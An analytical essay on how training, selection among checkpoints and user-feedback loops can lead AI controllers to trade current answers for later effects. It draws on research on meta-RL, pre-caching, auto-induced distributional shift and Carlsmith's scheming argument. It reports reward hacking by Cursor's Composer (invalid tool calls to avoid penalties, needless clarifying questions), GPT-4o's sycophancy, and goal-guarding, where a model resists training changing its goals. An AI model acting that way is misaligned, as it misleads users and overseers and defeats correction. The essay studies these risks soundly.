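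In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later replicated the comparison with tiny models trained on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76 compared with GPT-2's 0.12. Size alone therefore does not determine how much pre-caching matters. The texts and methods also differed. Wu and colleagues let later errors train the weights that read earlier hidden states, while Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too. Some of the larger gap may arise because the models read earlier hidden states less well, rather than because they prepare less.

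Rofin and colleagues also identify a third source of seemingly useless work, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a calculation helps at one position, the model may also do it at others where it has no use. They found that a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also represented squares that made no difference to the next move. Pre-caching contributed to this, but they estimated that shared weights contributed several times more.

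A controller that serves many queries could also do work that the current query doesn't need. It may be preparing for a later query, or repeating behaviour that helped with other queries during training. To tell which, observers would need to test whether the work continues when no later query can use it.

A test by Rofin and colleagues on Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion parameters, also supported the breadcrumbs explanation. They removed individual features from its hidden states and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. The features that most affected later predictions, relative to the next one, were often related to code and other formal text. But these features contributed less than others to predicting upcoming tokens from the current hidden state. Being able to read future tokens from a model's hidden states is therefore weak evidence that the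 model is preparing for them.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models working on text with a simple grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens. When they had to find a path, their computation before the first token contained information about much later steps, even with ordinary next-token training.

Developers can also encourage this kind of preparation by training a model to predict several tokens ahead. *LightMTP* (2026) measures the trade-off as an anticipation cost, which is how much next-token prediction worsens divided by how much prediction of later tokens improves. This ratio was about a hundred times as high for two existing methods as for the best LightMTP variant. At the model size tested, pushing anticipation far enough made next-token prediction worse.

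### From one text to a session

These experiments used passages, stories and games rather than conversations, so they do not show how much a model prepares for later queries while processing an earlier one. But the mechanism does not depend on where one query ends. If developers train a model on a whole conversation as one text, an error in the third answer can change how the model learns to process the first question.

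Training can encourage computation during one query that helps answer later ones, even if developers score each answer separately, so that a better third answer doesn't raise the first answer's score. The probability of the third answer's words still depends on hidden states from the first exchange. When training makes those words more likely, it also adjusts the computation that produced the hidden states, unless developers block the gradient or leave earlier exchanges out of the context.

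The model may therefore learn to store useful information while processing the first exchange. In a transformer, this preparation uses none of the token budget because every position gets the same amount of computation. Its only possible drawback is that it takes capacity away from the current prediction, and the 0.02 sacrificed in GPT-2 suggests that this effect may be small. Learning to write extra tokens for a later query, however, requires a reward that covers both queries.

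### Giving up the first attempt

Cross-episode meta-reinforcement learning provides such a reward. It trains a model over several attempts at an unfamiliar task, so that the model learns how to learn from its own experience. The model's weights do not change between attempts, but a record of earlier attempts stays in its context. Papers on the subject call each attempt an episode, but the reward is totalled over the whole set of attempts, so the set is the episode that determines the model's incentives.

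Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, apply the method to Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Their system, LaMer, allows three attempts and stops after a success. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The credit for an action in attempt n is

Gₙ = gₙ + 0.6·gₙ₊₁ + 0.36·gₙ₊₂

where gₙ is the reward from its own attempt and the other terms are the rewards from later attempts, if there are any. An action in a failed first attempt can thus earn 0.36 from a success in the third.

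Under this objective, the best choice can be a first attempt that is less likely to succeed. Suppose the agent gets a second attempt only if the first fails, and success on the second has a weight of 0.6. A cautious first attempt succeeds half the time, but the agent learns nothing from it, so the second also succeeds half the time. An exploratory first attempt succeeds 40% of the time, but its failure raises the second attempt's chance of success to 80%. The cautious plan is worth 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.65, and the exploratory plan is worth 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.688. The cautious plan would be better if only the first attempt counted, but the exploratory plan is better once the weight on the second attempt exceeds about 0.43.

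Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method they tried, which scored each attempt separately. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
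| WebShop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper, LaMer's success rate was 7.9 points lower on the first attempt but 19.3 points higher within three attempts. WebShop, a simulated shopping site, shows the same pattern. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, does not, which makes sense because the whole board is visible and there is less to discover on the first attempt.

These are the clearest measurements of something like investment in a language agent, but the lower first-attempt scores could also be because LaMer had less practice at starting a task without any history. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update. In ordinary training all 24 were first attempts, while LaMer used eight sequences of up to three attempts, so only eight were first attempts. The LaMer agent did try a wider variety of action sequences than the ordinarily trained one, which suggests exploration.

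The reflections are a clearer case, because the model writes them after an attempt has ended, too late to help with that attempt, and LaMer trains them on the reward from the next one. In Minesweeper, the agent also did better when it kept only its reflections as memory, solving 80.5% of tasks, compared with 69.5% when it kept only the record of its actions and 74.4% when it kept both.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design called ORBIT, which has no separate reflection step and no discount. The reward is the number of successes in a sequence of three attempts, and the advantage is that reward minus the average for a group of four sequences. If the four sequences contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes, their advantages are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Every action in the last sequence gets an advantage of 1, including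 actions in an attempt that failed. Training therefore rewards both useful exploration and pointless steps that happened to come before a success, and it takes many examples to separate the two.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on two others, mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. By the third attempt, it solved 55% of mazes, compared with 45% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 22% with neither kind of training. In Mastermind, the figures were 59%, 21% and 27%. The agent had therefore learned a way of using experience that carried over to new games.

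The evidence that ORBIT taught the agent to sacrifice the first attempt is weaker. After failing its first attempt in the maze, the ORBIT-trained agent visited 4.69 new locations on its second, compared with 4.11 for the ordinarily trained agent and 1.64 for the untrained one. Most of the increase over the untrained agent therefore occurred without any reward for later attempts. With a 14-billion-parameter model, success on the first attempt sometimes fell while later attempts improved. Lin, Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models may use the first attempt to gather information, which fits the results but remains an interpretation.

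Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, go further and try to make only the last attempt count. If Rₙ is the result of attempt n, they reward each attempt for its improvement over the one before. Over three attempts these rewards add up to

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

Early results cancel out, so a first attempt spent entirely on gathering information loses no reward. In training, however, Yang, Xu and colleagues discount rewards from later attempts by a factor of 0.6, which makes the cancellation incomplete. Ignoring any discount within an attempt, a success on the first attempt still adds a net 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to the return of the actions that produced it.

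MAGE solved 66.4% of WebShop tasks on the first attempt and 100% by the fifth. In Sokoban the figure rose from 40.6% to 77.3%. These percentages count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so they could not have fallen with further attempts. The comparison with other methods is more informative, though not conclusive. In that comparison, LaMer solved 70.3% of WebShop tasks, well below the 89.1% that Jiang and colleagues reported, so the two test set-ups evidently differed. MAGE also learned to adapt to opponents. In Tic-Tac-Toe it won 67.2% of the time by the last game, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

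Exploration does not have to put the current result at risk. *Meta-TTL* (2026) uses a second agent that reviews each attempt and writes guidance for the next. In one task, its guidance repeats the commands that are known to earn points before adding one new thing to try, so a failed experiment loses none of those points. The second agent also judges its own guidance: when the first agent followed it and still failed, the second agent concluded that the guidance was wrong and replaced it.

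All these agents repeat the same task, and in most of the tests the environment resets between attempts. A first attempt can change what the agent knows, but not which task comes next. The results therefore show that training can teach an agent to spend effort on information it can use later, but they don't test whether it would also learn to steer a user towards easier questions.

### Preparation that the reward leaves out

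An agent can stop preparing in advance when training no longer rewards it. Li and Shi (2026) studied voice agents that reason while the user is still speaking in *Never Stop Thinking*. If a user mentions the weather in Denver early in a long sentence, the agent can look up the forecast before the sentence ends. At one stage of training, the agent made such early calls on 100% of the requests that allowed them.

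Li and Shi then continued training with a reward that mostly measured whether answers were correct, thorough and brief. It added a bonus of 0.4 for an early call on requests that needed one tool, and nothing on those that needed two in sequence. Early calls fell to 21%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the simulated tools responded quickly, but on a live system users would have waited longer. When Li and Shi raised the bonus to 0.5 and applied it to both kinds of request, early calls recovered to 61%, with a typical lead of three seconds. Overall accuracy was 80% with either reward.

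They conclude that optimisation sacrifices whatever the reward omits. Their numbers support a slightly different claim, that the size of a reward matters as well as its presence. Early calls became rare even though the first reward scheme rewarded some of them. A correct answer earned 1.0, and waiting for the full sentence may have been the safer way to earn it. Restoring the reward did not bring back all of the lost behaviour.

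An early lookup serves the user's current request, so it is not work done for a later query. But further training could eliminate notes written for later queries in the same way if it penalises token use and scores each answer separately, even when the model has a memory that makes the notes useful.

### Who asked for the investment

In the cross-episode methods, designers scored several attempts together to encourage work in early attempts that helps later ones. LaMer's discount sets how much a later success adds to an earlier attempt's score. Horvitz's rule for interrupting the current problem is an equally explicit instruction to prepare for later ones. Idle-time preparation and sleep-time compute also follow instructions, but they take nothing away from the current query.

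Pre-caching is different because the training objective doesn't explicitly reward it. The objective measures only the accuracy of each prediction, but training also adjusts earlier computation to reduce later errors, so models learned to prepare for later predictions. They prepared extensively in the synthetic task. In ordinary text, the measured sacrifice was small, at least in GPT-2, and consisted of internal capacity rather than extra tokens or deliberately worse answers.

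Designers can also unintentionally reward work done now for later queries. If a company scores a support chatbot once per conversation, perhaps because customers leave only one rating, the whole conversation becomes a single episode. The chatbot would then earn credit for a clarifying question that delays the first answer but improves the third, and also for a first answer that discourages the customer from raising a harder problem later.

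## Learning rules that reward effects on later episodes

Developers can score every answer separately and still end up with a controller that does worse on one query in order to do better on later ones. This can happen because what a system learns depends on the reward, on the learning rule that turns rewards into changes to the weights, and on any process that chooses between finished versions of a model.

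### Two meanings of "episode"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit of behaviour, such as a game of chess or a conversation, that developers reward at its end. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Developers choose the intuitive episode, but the incentivized episode depends on the whole training process, and developers can be wrong about its length.

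The unit a developer calls an episode often matches the period over which training rewards an action's effects. If a chess program starts every game from the same position, nothing it does in one game can affect the next. The two may not match in Carlsmith's example, where an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Calling each day an episode does not settle whether training will teach the agent to take or to give. A developer would be wrong to treat each token as an episode, because training also uses errors on later tokens to adjust the computation at earlier ones, as the experiments on pre-caching showed.

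The incentivized episode cannot extend past the end of training. If training ends in June, no update can respond to what an action causes in August. Training can still favour long-term effects if the reward depends on an accurate forecast. For example, a company might reward each answer immediately according to a prediction of whether the user will return next month. Carlsmith's definition excludes such predicted effects because it counts only consequences that occur before the update that responds to them.

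### Hidden and revealed incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports early experiments on this question. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the distribution of its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. Such shifts can also be desirable. A good collision alarm changes its future inputs by making collisions rarer.

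An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would show the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive is hidden if it is present but not revealed.

If some users are harder to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive them away. This incentive stays hidden if the learning rule does not account for who visits next. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect, perhaps because working out which articles drive people away is too hard. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

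Hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour it would encourage. A recommender can still change its users' interests by accident, but training will not favour an article for having that effect. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed, since good arguments and new evidence should be able to change those preferences.

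### A game against one's past self

In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Each round, it cooperates or defects without seeing that move, and its reward depends on both moves.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so a move should earn credit only for the reward in its own round. An agent passes the test if it learns to defect. The test favours agents that ignore later rounds because they have no incentive to change the conditions they will meet in those rounds.

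The other test uses supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict given targets. There are no inputs and two targets, both random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target will be zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first target's variance from the next step's error. Over many steps, this lowers the total error if that variance is above 0.25. A system fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for the second target.

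Ordinary gradient learners passed both tests. In the game, a basic policy-gradient method called REINFORCE adjusts the agent's policy, a single number that sets its probability of defecting. If the agent cooperates with probability p, its long-run average reward is (p − 1)/2, which rises with p. But with a zero discount factor, REINFORCE compares the two moves within one round, where cooperating always lowers the reward by 1/2. A move in this game affects a later reward, unlike an action on a separate query, but the learning rule leaves that effect out.

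The game is also a case where the incentivized episode may not cover everything the updates are causally sensitive to. Each reward depends partly on the previous move, and each update depends on the reward, so earlier moves affect later updates. But the benefit of having cooperated last time is the same whichever move the agent makes now, so it cancels out on average. A later effect creates an incentive only if training connects it to the move that caused it, or to a policy that tends to make such moves.

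### What selection among learners adds

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that selects among whole learners on top of ordinary gradient training. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, it ranks the learners by performance, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. It copies weights as well as settings, so it can spread a behaviour directly. In the two tests, the ranking used only the reward or error on the last of the T steps.

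With this addition, the learners often failed both tests, although the reward and the zero discount factor stayed the same. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain a few unusually successful cooperators for the outer loop to copy. They were also more common with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection.

The simpler of two explanations is that the outer loop scores a longer stretch of behaviour than the inner learning rule does. A learner that cooperates on the second-last step of an interval gets one more point on the last step than if it had defected, and that point counts towards its ranking. To isolate this mechanism, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the sum of the last T rewards. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than one.

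Population-based training produced cooperation even when T was one, so a longer horizon cannot be the whole explanation. The other mechanism is a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it inherited. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last round, so it starts from a better position. If its probability of cooperating, p, has not changed, its expected reward in any single round is (p − 1)/2, which increases with p. Ranking learners on one round therefore favours cooperators.

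A small example from Krueger and colleagues shows how this can protect cooperation. Five agents cooperate and each receives 0. One then defects and gets 1/2 because it cooperated last round, so the outer loop copies it over a second agent. In the next round, the copy gets 1/2 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector gets −1/2. The loop then copies one defector over the other, so there are still two defectors. By the same rules, both defectors get −1/2 in the following round while the three cooperators still get 0, and the loop starts to replace defectors with cooperators.

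Correlation can have this effect without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each move from the rewards that followed it. With a zero discount factor, the estimate is the average immediate reward. If both states were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But if an agent mostly defects after defecting and cooperates after cooperating, the average for defecting moves towards −1/2 and the average for cooperating moves towards 0, which can make the two estimates about equal.

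In three of the five runs shown, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. This can last partly because of how the agent's value estimates change. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional random defection usually earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row and gets −1/2 for every defection after the first. The estimate for defecting then falls, and the agent returns to cooperating.

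Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it in the better state. Without this help, it always learned to defect. When given this help, 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperated, and this persisted when the runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000. So a rule that uses only the current reward can sustain investment. The tests used tiny learners, so they cannot show how often this happens in larger systems.

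### Moving learners between environments

Both mechanisms depend on a learner encountering the results of its own earlier moves. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment. With 100 learners and 100 copies, each learner makes one move in a copy and returns to it only after making one move in each of the other 99.

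A learner that cooperates now loses 1/2 point and leaves the extra point to whichever learner arrives next, which lowers its own ranking and raises a competitor's. In both tests, context swapping reduced investment to nearly the level of ordinary learners, and it stopped every Q-learning agent from settling on cooperation. It worked least well with only ten learners and selection after every step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

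Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation. Krueger and colleagues modelled a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network learned to predict which article the current user would click, and used its predictions to choose the top story. Users who liked the top story became more likely to return, and seeing a story always increased a user's interest in that topic. Both effects were built into the simulation, so the audience would change whether or not the recommender had an incentive to change it.

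The researchers compared 20 recommenders trained in the ordinary way with 20 under population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 trials, selection made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and increased the overall change in interests. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience.

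Faster learning could explain some of this, since a recommender that quickly finds what people like may also change them sooner. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. The audience changed less under selection than under ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. This supports their view that only fairly good recommenders could benefit from changing the audience, although the comparison cannot rule out other differences between the two groups. The pattern also depended on the settings, holding when the types of user were about equally common at the start and when the audience changed faster than individual interests.

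Under population-based training, context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far the audience changed. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made learning harder. The method relies on all copies of the environment being alike, but here each copy developed its own audience, so what worked in one could be wrong in the next. Krueger and colleagues concluded that systems of this kind need a different remedy.

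### When an answer changes the next question

An inference controller may face the same sort of incentive, because its answers influence what users ask next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) includes changes in users' prompts in its evaluation of interactive systems, and argues that people can adapt to a language model more freely than they could to earlier recommenders. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which developers train models on people's preferences and the models' output changes those preferences. An answer can therefore affect how users judge later answers as well as which questions they ask.

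Suppose that half of a user's questions are easy, with a 0.90 chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 0.50 chance. The controller can have the model end its answer with a suggested follow-up question, which uses tokens worth 0.05. After a suggestion, the next question is easy 80% of the time. Suggestions therefore raise the average net value of a query from 0.70 to 0.82 − 0.05 = 0.77, although the model is no better at answering either kind of question.

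If each query is scored separately, a policy-gradient method will make the suggestions rarer, because a suggestion lowers the score of its own query by 0.05 and gets no credit for its effect on the next one. Suppose the operator has two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), one that makes suggestions and one that doesn't. The operator gives each its own group of users for a month and keeps the one with the higher average. The checkpoint that makes suggestions averages 0.77 and the other averages 0.70, so the operator keeps the first. Selection therefore rewards the effect on later queries, which training did not, even though each score still covers one query.

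The equivalent of context swapping would be to assign each question, rather than each user, to a checkpoint at random. Both checkpoints would then receive the same mix of questions, 65% of them easy. The checkpoint without suggestions would score 0.76 and the one with suggestions 0.71, so the operator would keep the one without suggestions. As in the news simulation, this would work less well if users' histories diverged, for instance because each checkpoint had stored its own memory of a user.

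The correlation that misled Q-learning can also mislead a controller. Suppose the operator keeps the logs from the month-long trial and trains a new controller on the average score of answers with and without a suggestion. Overall, a suggestion appears to add 0.07. But within each difficulty level, answers with suggestions score 0.05 lower on average: 0.85 against 0.90 on easy questions, and 0.45 against 0.50 on hard ones. The suggestion looks good only because the checkpoint that made it had also received easier questions. A controller that can tell easy questions from hard ones will avoid this error. The agent in the game could not see the state it had inherited, but an inference controller can read the query, so the correlation should mislead it less when the query shows how hard it is.

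### Choosing versions by user behaviour

Many developers use some kind of outer loop, although most of these loops are much weaker than population-based training. For example, a team that tries several learning rates and keeps the best result selects only once and doesn't copy weights between learners. Carlsmith expects such outer loops often to have much less influence than gradient descent. But if the discount factor were one of the settings searched and the team ranked the results by long-run performance, the search would tend to pick a longer horizon, which could directly undo a deliberate limit.

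OpenAI adjusts the effort of its reasoning models partly in response to users. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it lowered two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 on January 10, 2026, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. It lowered the standard setting slightly again on February 3. OpenAI attributes such changes to "ongoing experiments" on the balance between quality and speed. In effect, it is changing the penalty on compute based on how people behave. It does not say how long the experiments lasted or whether they measured satisfaction with one response or use over several weeks. A single setting for everyone also leaves little room for a strategy that treats one query differently to benefit another.

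The router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 is a learned inference controller because it decides for each question whether to use a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists three of the signals on which OpenAI continuously trains the router. Measured correctness concerns one answer, and a preference rate normally compares responses to one prompt. The third signal is users switching models, which may happen several questions after an answer. The card's description of the router does not specify how long after an answer a switch still counts, or whether one switch can affect the credit for several earlier decisions. If it can, the router's incentivized episode is longer than one query.

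On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and low-cost Go plans to the reasoning model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* present the change as a way to maximise choice. *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, published by The Decoder, reports a different reason from an unnamed source, who said that the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning can take minutes. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%.

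If the source is right, this was a selection step with a horizon well beyond the query. Whether someone returns tomorrow depends on today's answers as a whole, so a controller could do better on this measure by accepting worse but faster answers. However, people made this decision, and only once. It removed a controller without training one to keep users coming back. Repeatedly selecting routers by daily active users would create a much stronger incentive.

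The best-documented case of choosing a checkpoint by user metrics is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the company tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users' responses were positive.

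A thumbs-up usually concerns one response, so the added reward did not necessarily favour effects on later queries. Patterns of use can cover many sessions, but OpenAI does not say how long the trial ran or how much weight it gave this measure. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. On this account, the model became sycophantic because the signal covered too short a period, which is the opposite of learned investment. The obvious remedy, a signal that covers weeks of use, would penalise flattery that people come to regret, but it would also reward a model for changing what those people later want and ask.

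OpenAI had released five such major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. That is few rounds of selection compared with an outer loop that selects every ten steps, although the company tests many smaller changes separately before combining them into an update.

### Training on live traffic

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models far more often, using rewards from people at work. On this live traffic, a suggestion changes the code that the model reads next, and perhaps the programmer's habits. Cursor also trains in simulation. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 conference talk about that training, the unit is one attempt to respond to a query, and the model can make different attempts from the same starting state. An attempt in simulation cannot affect the next query, so the training gives no incentive to influence later queries.

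In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how Cursor trains the model that predicts a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept with probability p, a suggestion is worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. Cursor releases a checkpoint, collects the reactions and has data for the next update within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together these figures imply about the same number of accepted suggestions as before, with far fewer unwanted ones.

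This simple reward covers only the response to one suggestion. An open-source imitation, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, sets an explicit time limit. It counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or does not accept it within ten seconds. An accepted suggestion earns nothing extra for making the next piece of code easier to predict. Predictable code would raise the acceptance rate, so there is an incentive to produce it, but this reward and learning rule should keep that incentive hidden.

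Jackson and colleagues mention that Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on the chance to move to another place in the code and make further suggestions there. The model may therefore earn credit for a suggestion because it makes the next one possible. Jackson and colleagues do not specify how many further suggestions count, so the length of the incentivized episode is unknown.

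Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit.

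In trials with users, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both measures depend on what happens after an answer ends. If dissatisfied follow-ups also enter the reward, the score for one query depends on what the user writes next. A better answer would reduce complaints, but so would an answer that hid a problem until later. Jackson and colleagues do not list every signal in the reward or say how long an edit must stay in the codebase to count.

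Frequent updates do not by themselves reward effects on later queries. An edit that Composer makes in the morning can change the code that the afternoon's checkpoint works on. But with policy-gradient training and a separate score for each edit, the morning's edit gets no credit for the afternoon's results. Before release, Cursor uses its evaluation suites to check each checkpoint for regressions. On tests with fixed tasks, a checkpoint cannot score higher by having influenced users. Comparisons on live users can reward such influence, particularly if each user stays with one checkpoint throughout.

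Composer did learn two ways to exploit its reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second case, which looks more like investment, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

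A model that asks a clarifying question makes less progress now but may make a better edit later, much as with an exploratory first attempt. But Jackson and colleagues give a simpler explanation: the model received no penalty for code it did not write. Asking a question therefore improved its score immediately, even if the question was useless. The user lost time, and any harder work moved to a later turn. This is better evidence that the controller ignores later turns than that it accepts a lower score now to improve them. An evaluator could distinguish the two by checking whether the model still asked questions often when the answers could not help with any later edit.

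Cursor expects Composer to work on longer tasks in the background, while users check in every few hours or less often to judge a complete result. A single score would then cover many more decisions, and early decisions could be rewarded for their effects hours later. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A checkpoint trained and used within one organisation would repeatedly encounter code and working habits that earlier checkpoints had helped to shape, which context swapping was meant to prevent.

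## Goals that extend beyond the training episode

In the cases so far, a controller learned to give up something on one query to benefit a later one because the later result fed back into its training. A controller might also come to choose actions for their effects on later queries even if no update ever rewarded it for those effects. Carlsmith sets out the argument for this possibility in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well during training to gain power later.

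### Gold coins now or over all time

Suppose developers train an agent in ten-minute episodes and reward it for each gold coin it collects. It might learn the goal "get gold coins in this episode", or it might learn "get gold coins over all time". If the agent doesn't know that other episodes exist, or rarely has a chance to give up coins in one episode for more in a later one, both goals lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. The behaviour differs once the agent works somewhere its actions have lasting effects, because only an agent with the second goal would give up one coin today for two next week.

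The argument assumes that goals have no time limit unless something adds one. It also assumes that a model with a long-range goal can earn as much reward within the episode as one with a short-range goal, so training does nothing to remove the long-range goal.

To support the premise about time limits, Carlsmith imagines a model that gets five minutes for each mathematics problem. "Solve the problem I've been given" is a natural goal for it to learn, and that goal has no time limit. Even if a model learns a limit, that limit may not be in minutes or days. The model might learn to finish within 100 clicks, which could take seconds in a simulation and weeks with a user who is slow to reply. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals more likely to outlast the episode.

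But some goals stay within the episode even without a time limit. Carlsmith's example is a model that cares whether its answer is honest but not about what the answer causes. "Give this question as much computation as it deserves" is a similar goal for an inference controller. Without a time limit, goals about results in the world, such as answering as many questions correctly as possible, more plausibly extend beyond the episode.

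Let R(a) be the net value of the current query if the controller takes action a, and F(a) the total net value of all later queries. A short-range controller maximises R(a), and a long-range one maximises R(a) + F(a). If the training queries are separate and the controller has no memory, F is the same for every action, so both controllers choose the same action and the premise about equal reward holds. If the operator adds a memory after training, only the long-range controller would write the note from the first section's example, which lowers the current query's value by 0.06 and raises the next one's by 0.10. As the policy-gradient argument showed, training on separate queries never rewards such notes, but it also never tests whether the controller would write them if they could help later queries.

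Carlsmith states that, by definition, training does not directly push a model towards goals beyond the incentivized episode. One reader objected in a published comment that a definition cannot establish this. It specifies which events caused the updates, but not which goals the updates strengthened. If developers could read a model's goals from its internal activity and rewarded signs of caring about next year, every update would respond to something that had already happened, yet the training would push directly towards a long-range goal.

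A more ordinary case is a reward based on a forecast, such as whether the user will return next month. A model would score well if it learned to make the same forecast and chose its answers accordingly. A long-range goal could also earn more reward because it takes up less of the network, leaving more capacity for the task. The reader concludes that training can favour a long-range goal as long as the goal correlates reliably with high reward in the episode. This objection seems right, although it doesn't show how often such correlations occur. If no training score depends on a later query, training cannot reward effects on later queries, but it can still favour a system whose goals include those effects.

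### Why training might remove such a goal

A model often loses reward when it acts on a long-range goal, though it loses none if the goal never changes its behaviour. In Carlsmith's example, the mathematics model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century. Even if the letter made a solution more likely in the long run, the model would get no reward for it, so training would make such letters rarer.

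Merely thinking about later queries can also lower the reward. Suppose a reasoning model uses 200 tokens per query to consider how its answer might affect later ones, and the reward function subtracts 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. The reward falls by 0.002, which is tiny compared with the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so the habit might last a long time. The pressure against it can be stronger under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and so can magnify even a difference this small.

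Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) raises a similar doubt about models that seek reward only as a means to a long-term goal. Such a model needs extra reasoning to connect the reward to the goal. If that reasoning never makes a difference during training, it may disappear, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake. However, a goal can also influence behaviour through habits that need no explicit reasoning, and a penalty on tokens would not affect those habits.

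Developers can also train an agent not to pursue long-range goals. They can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalise it for waiting. For an inference controller, they could connect pairs of training queries through a memory and score each query separately. Training would then make the controller less likely to leave notes for the next query.

This test works best before the model has situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how its training works. A model with this awareness might foresee that taking the trade would lead training to change its goal, and so refuse the trade. Researchers call this goal-guarding. The agent that wants coins over all time would then make the same choice as the one that wants coins in this episode, so developers could not use the test to tell them apart.

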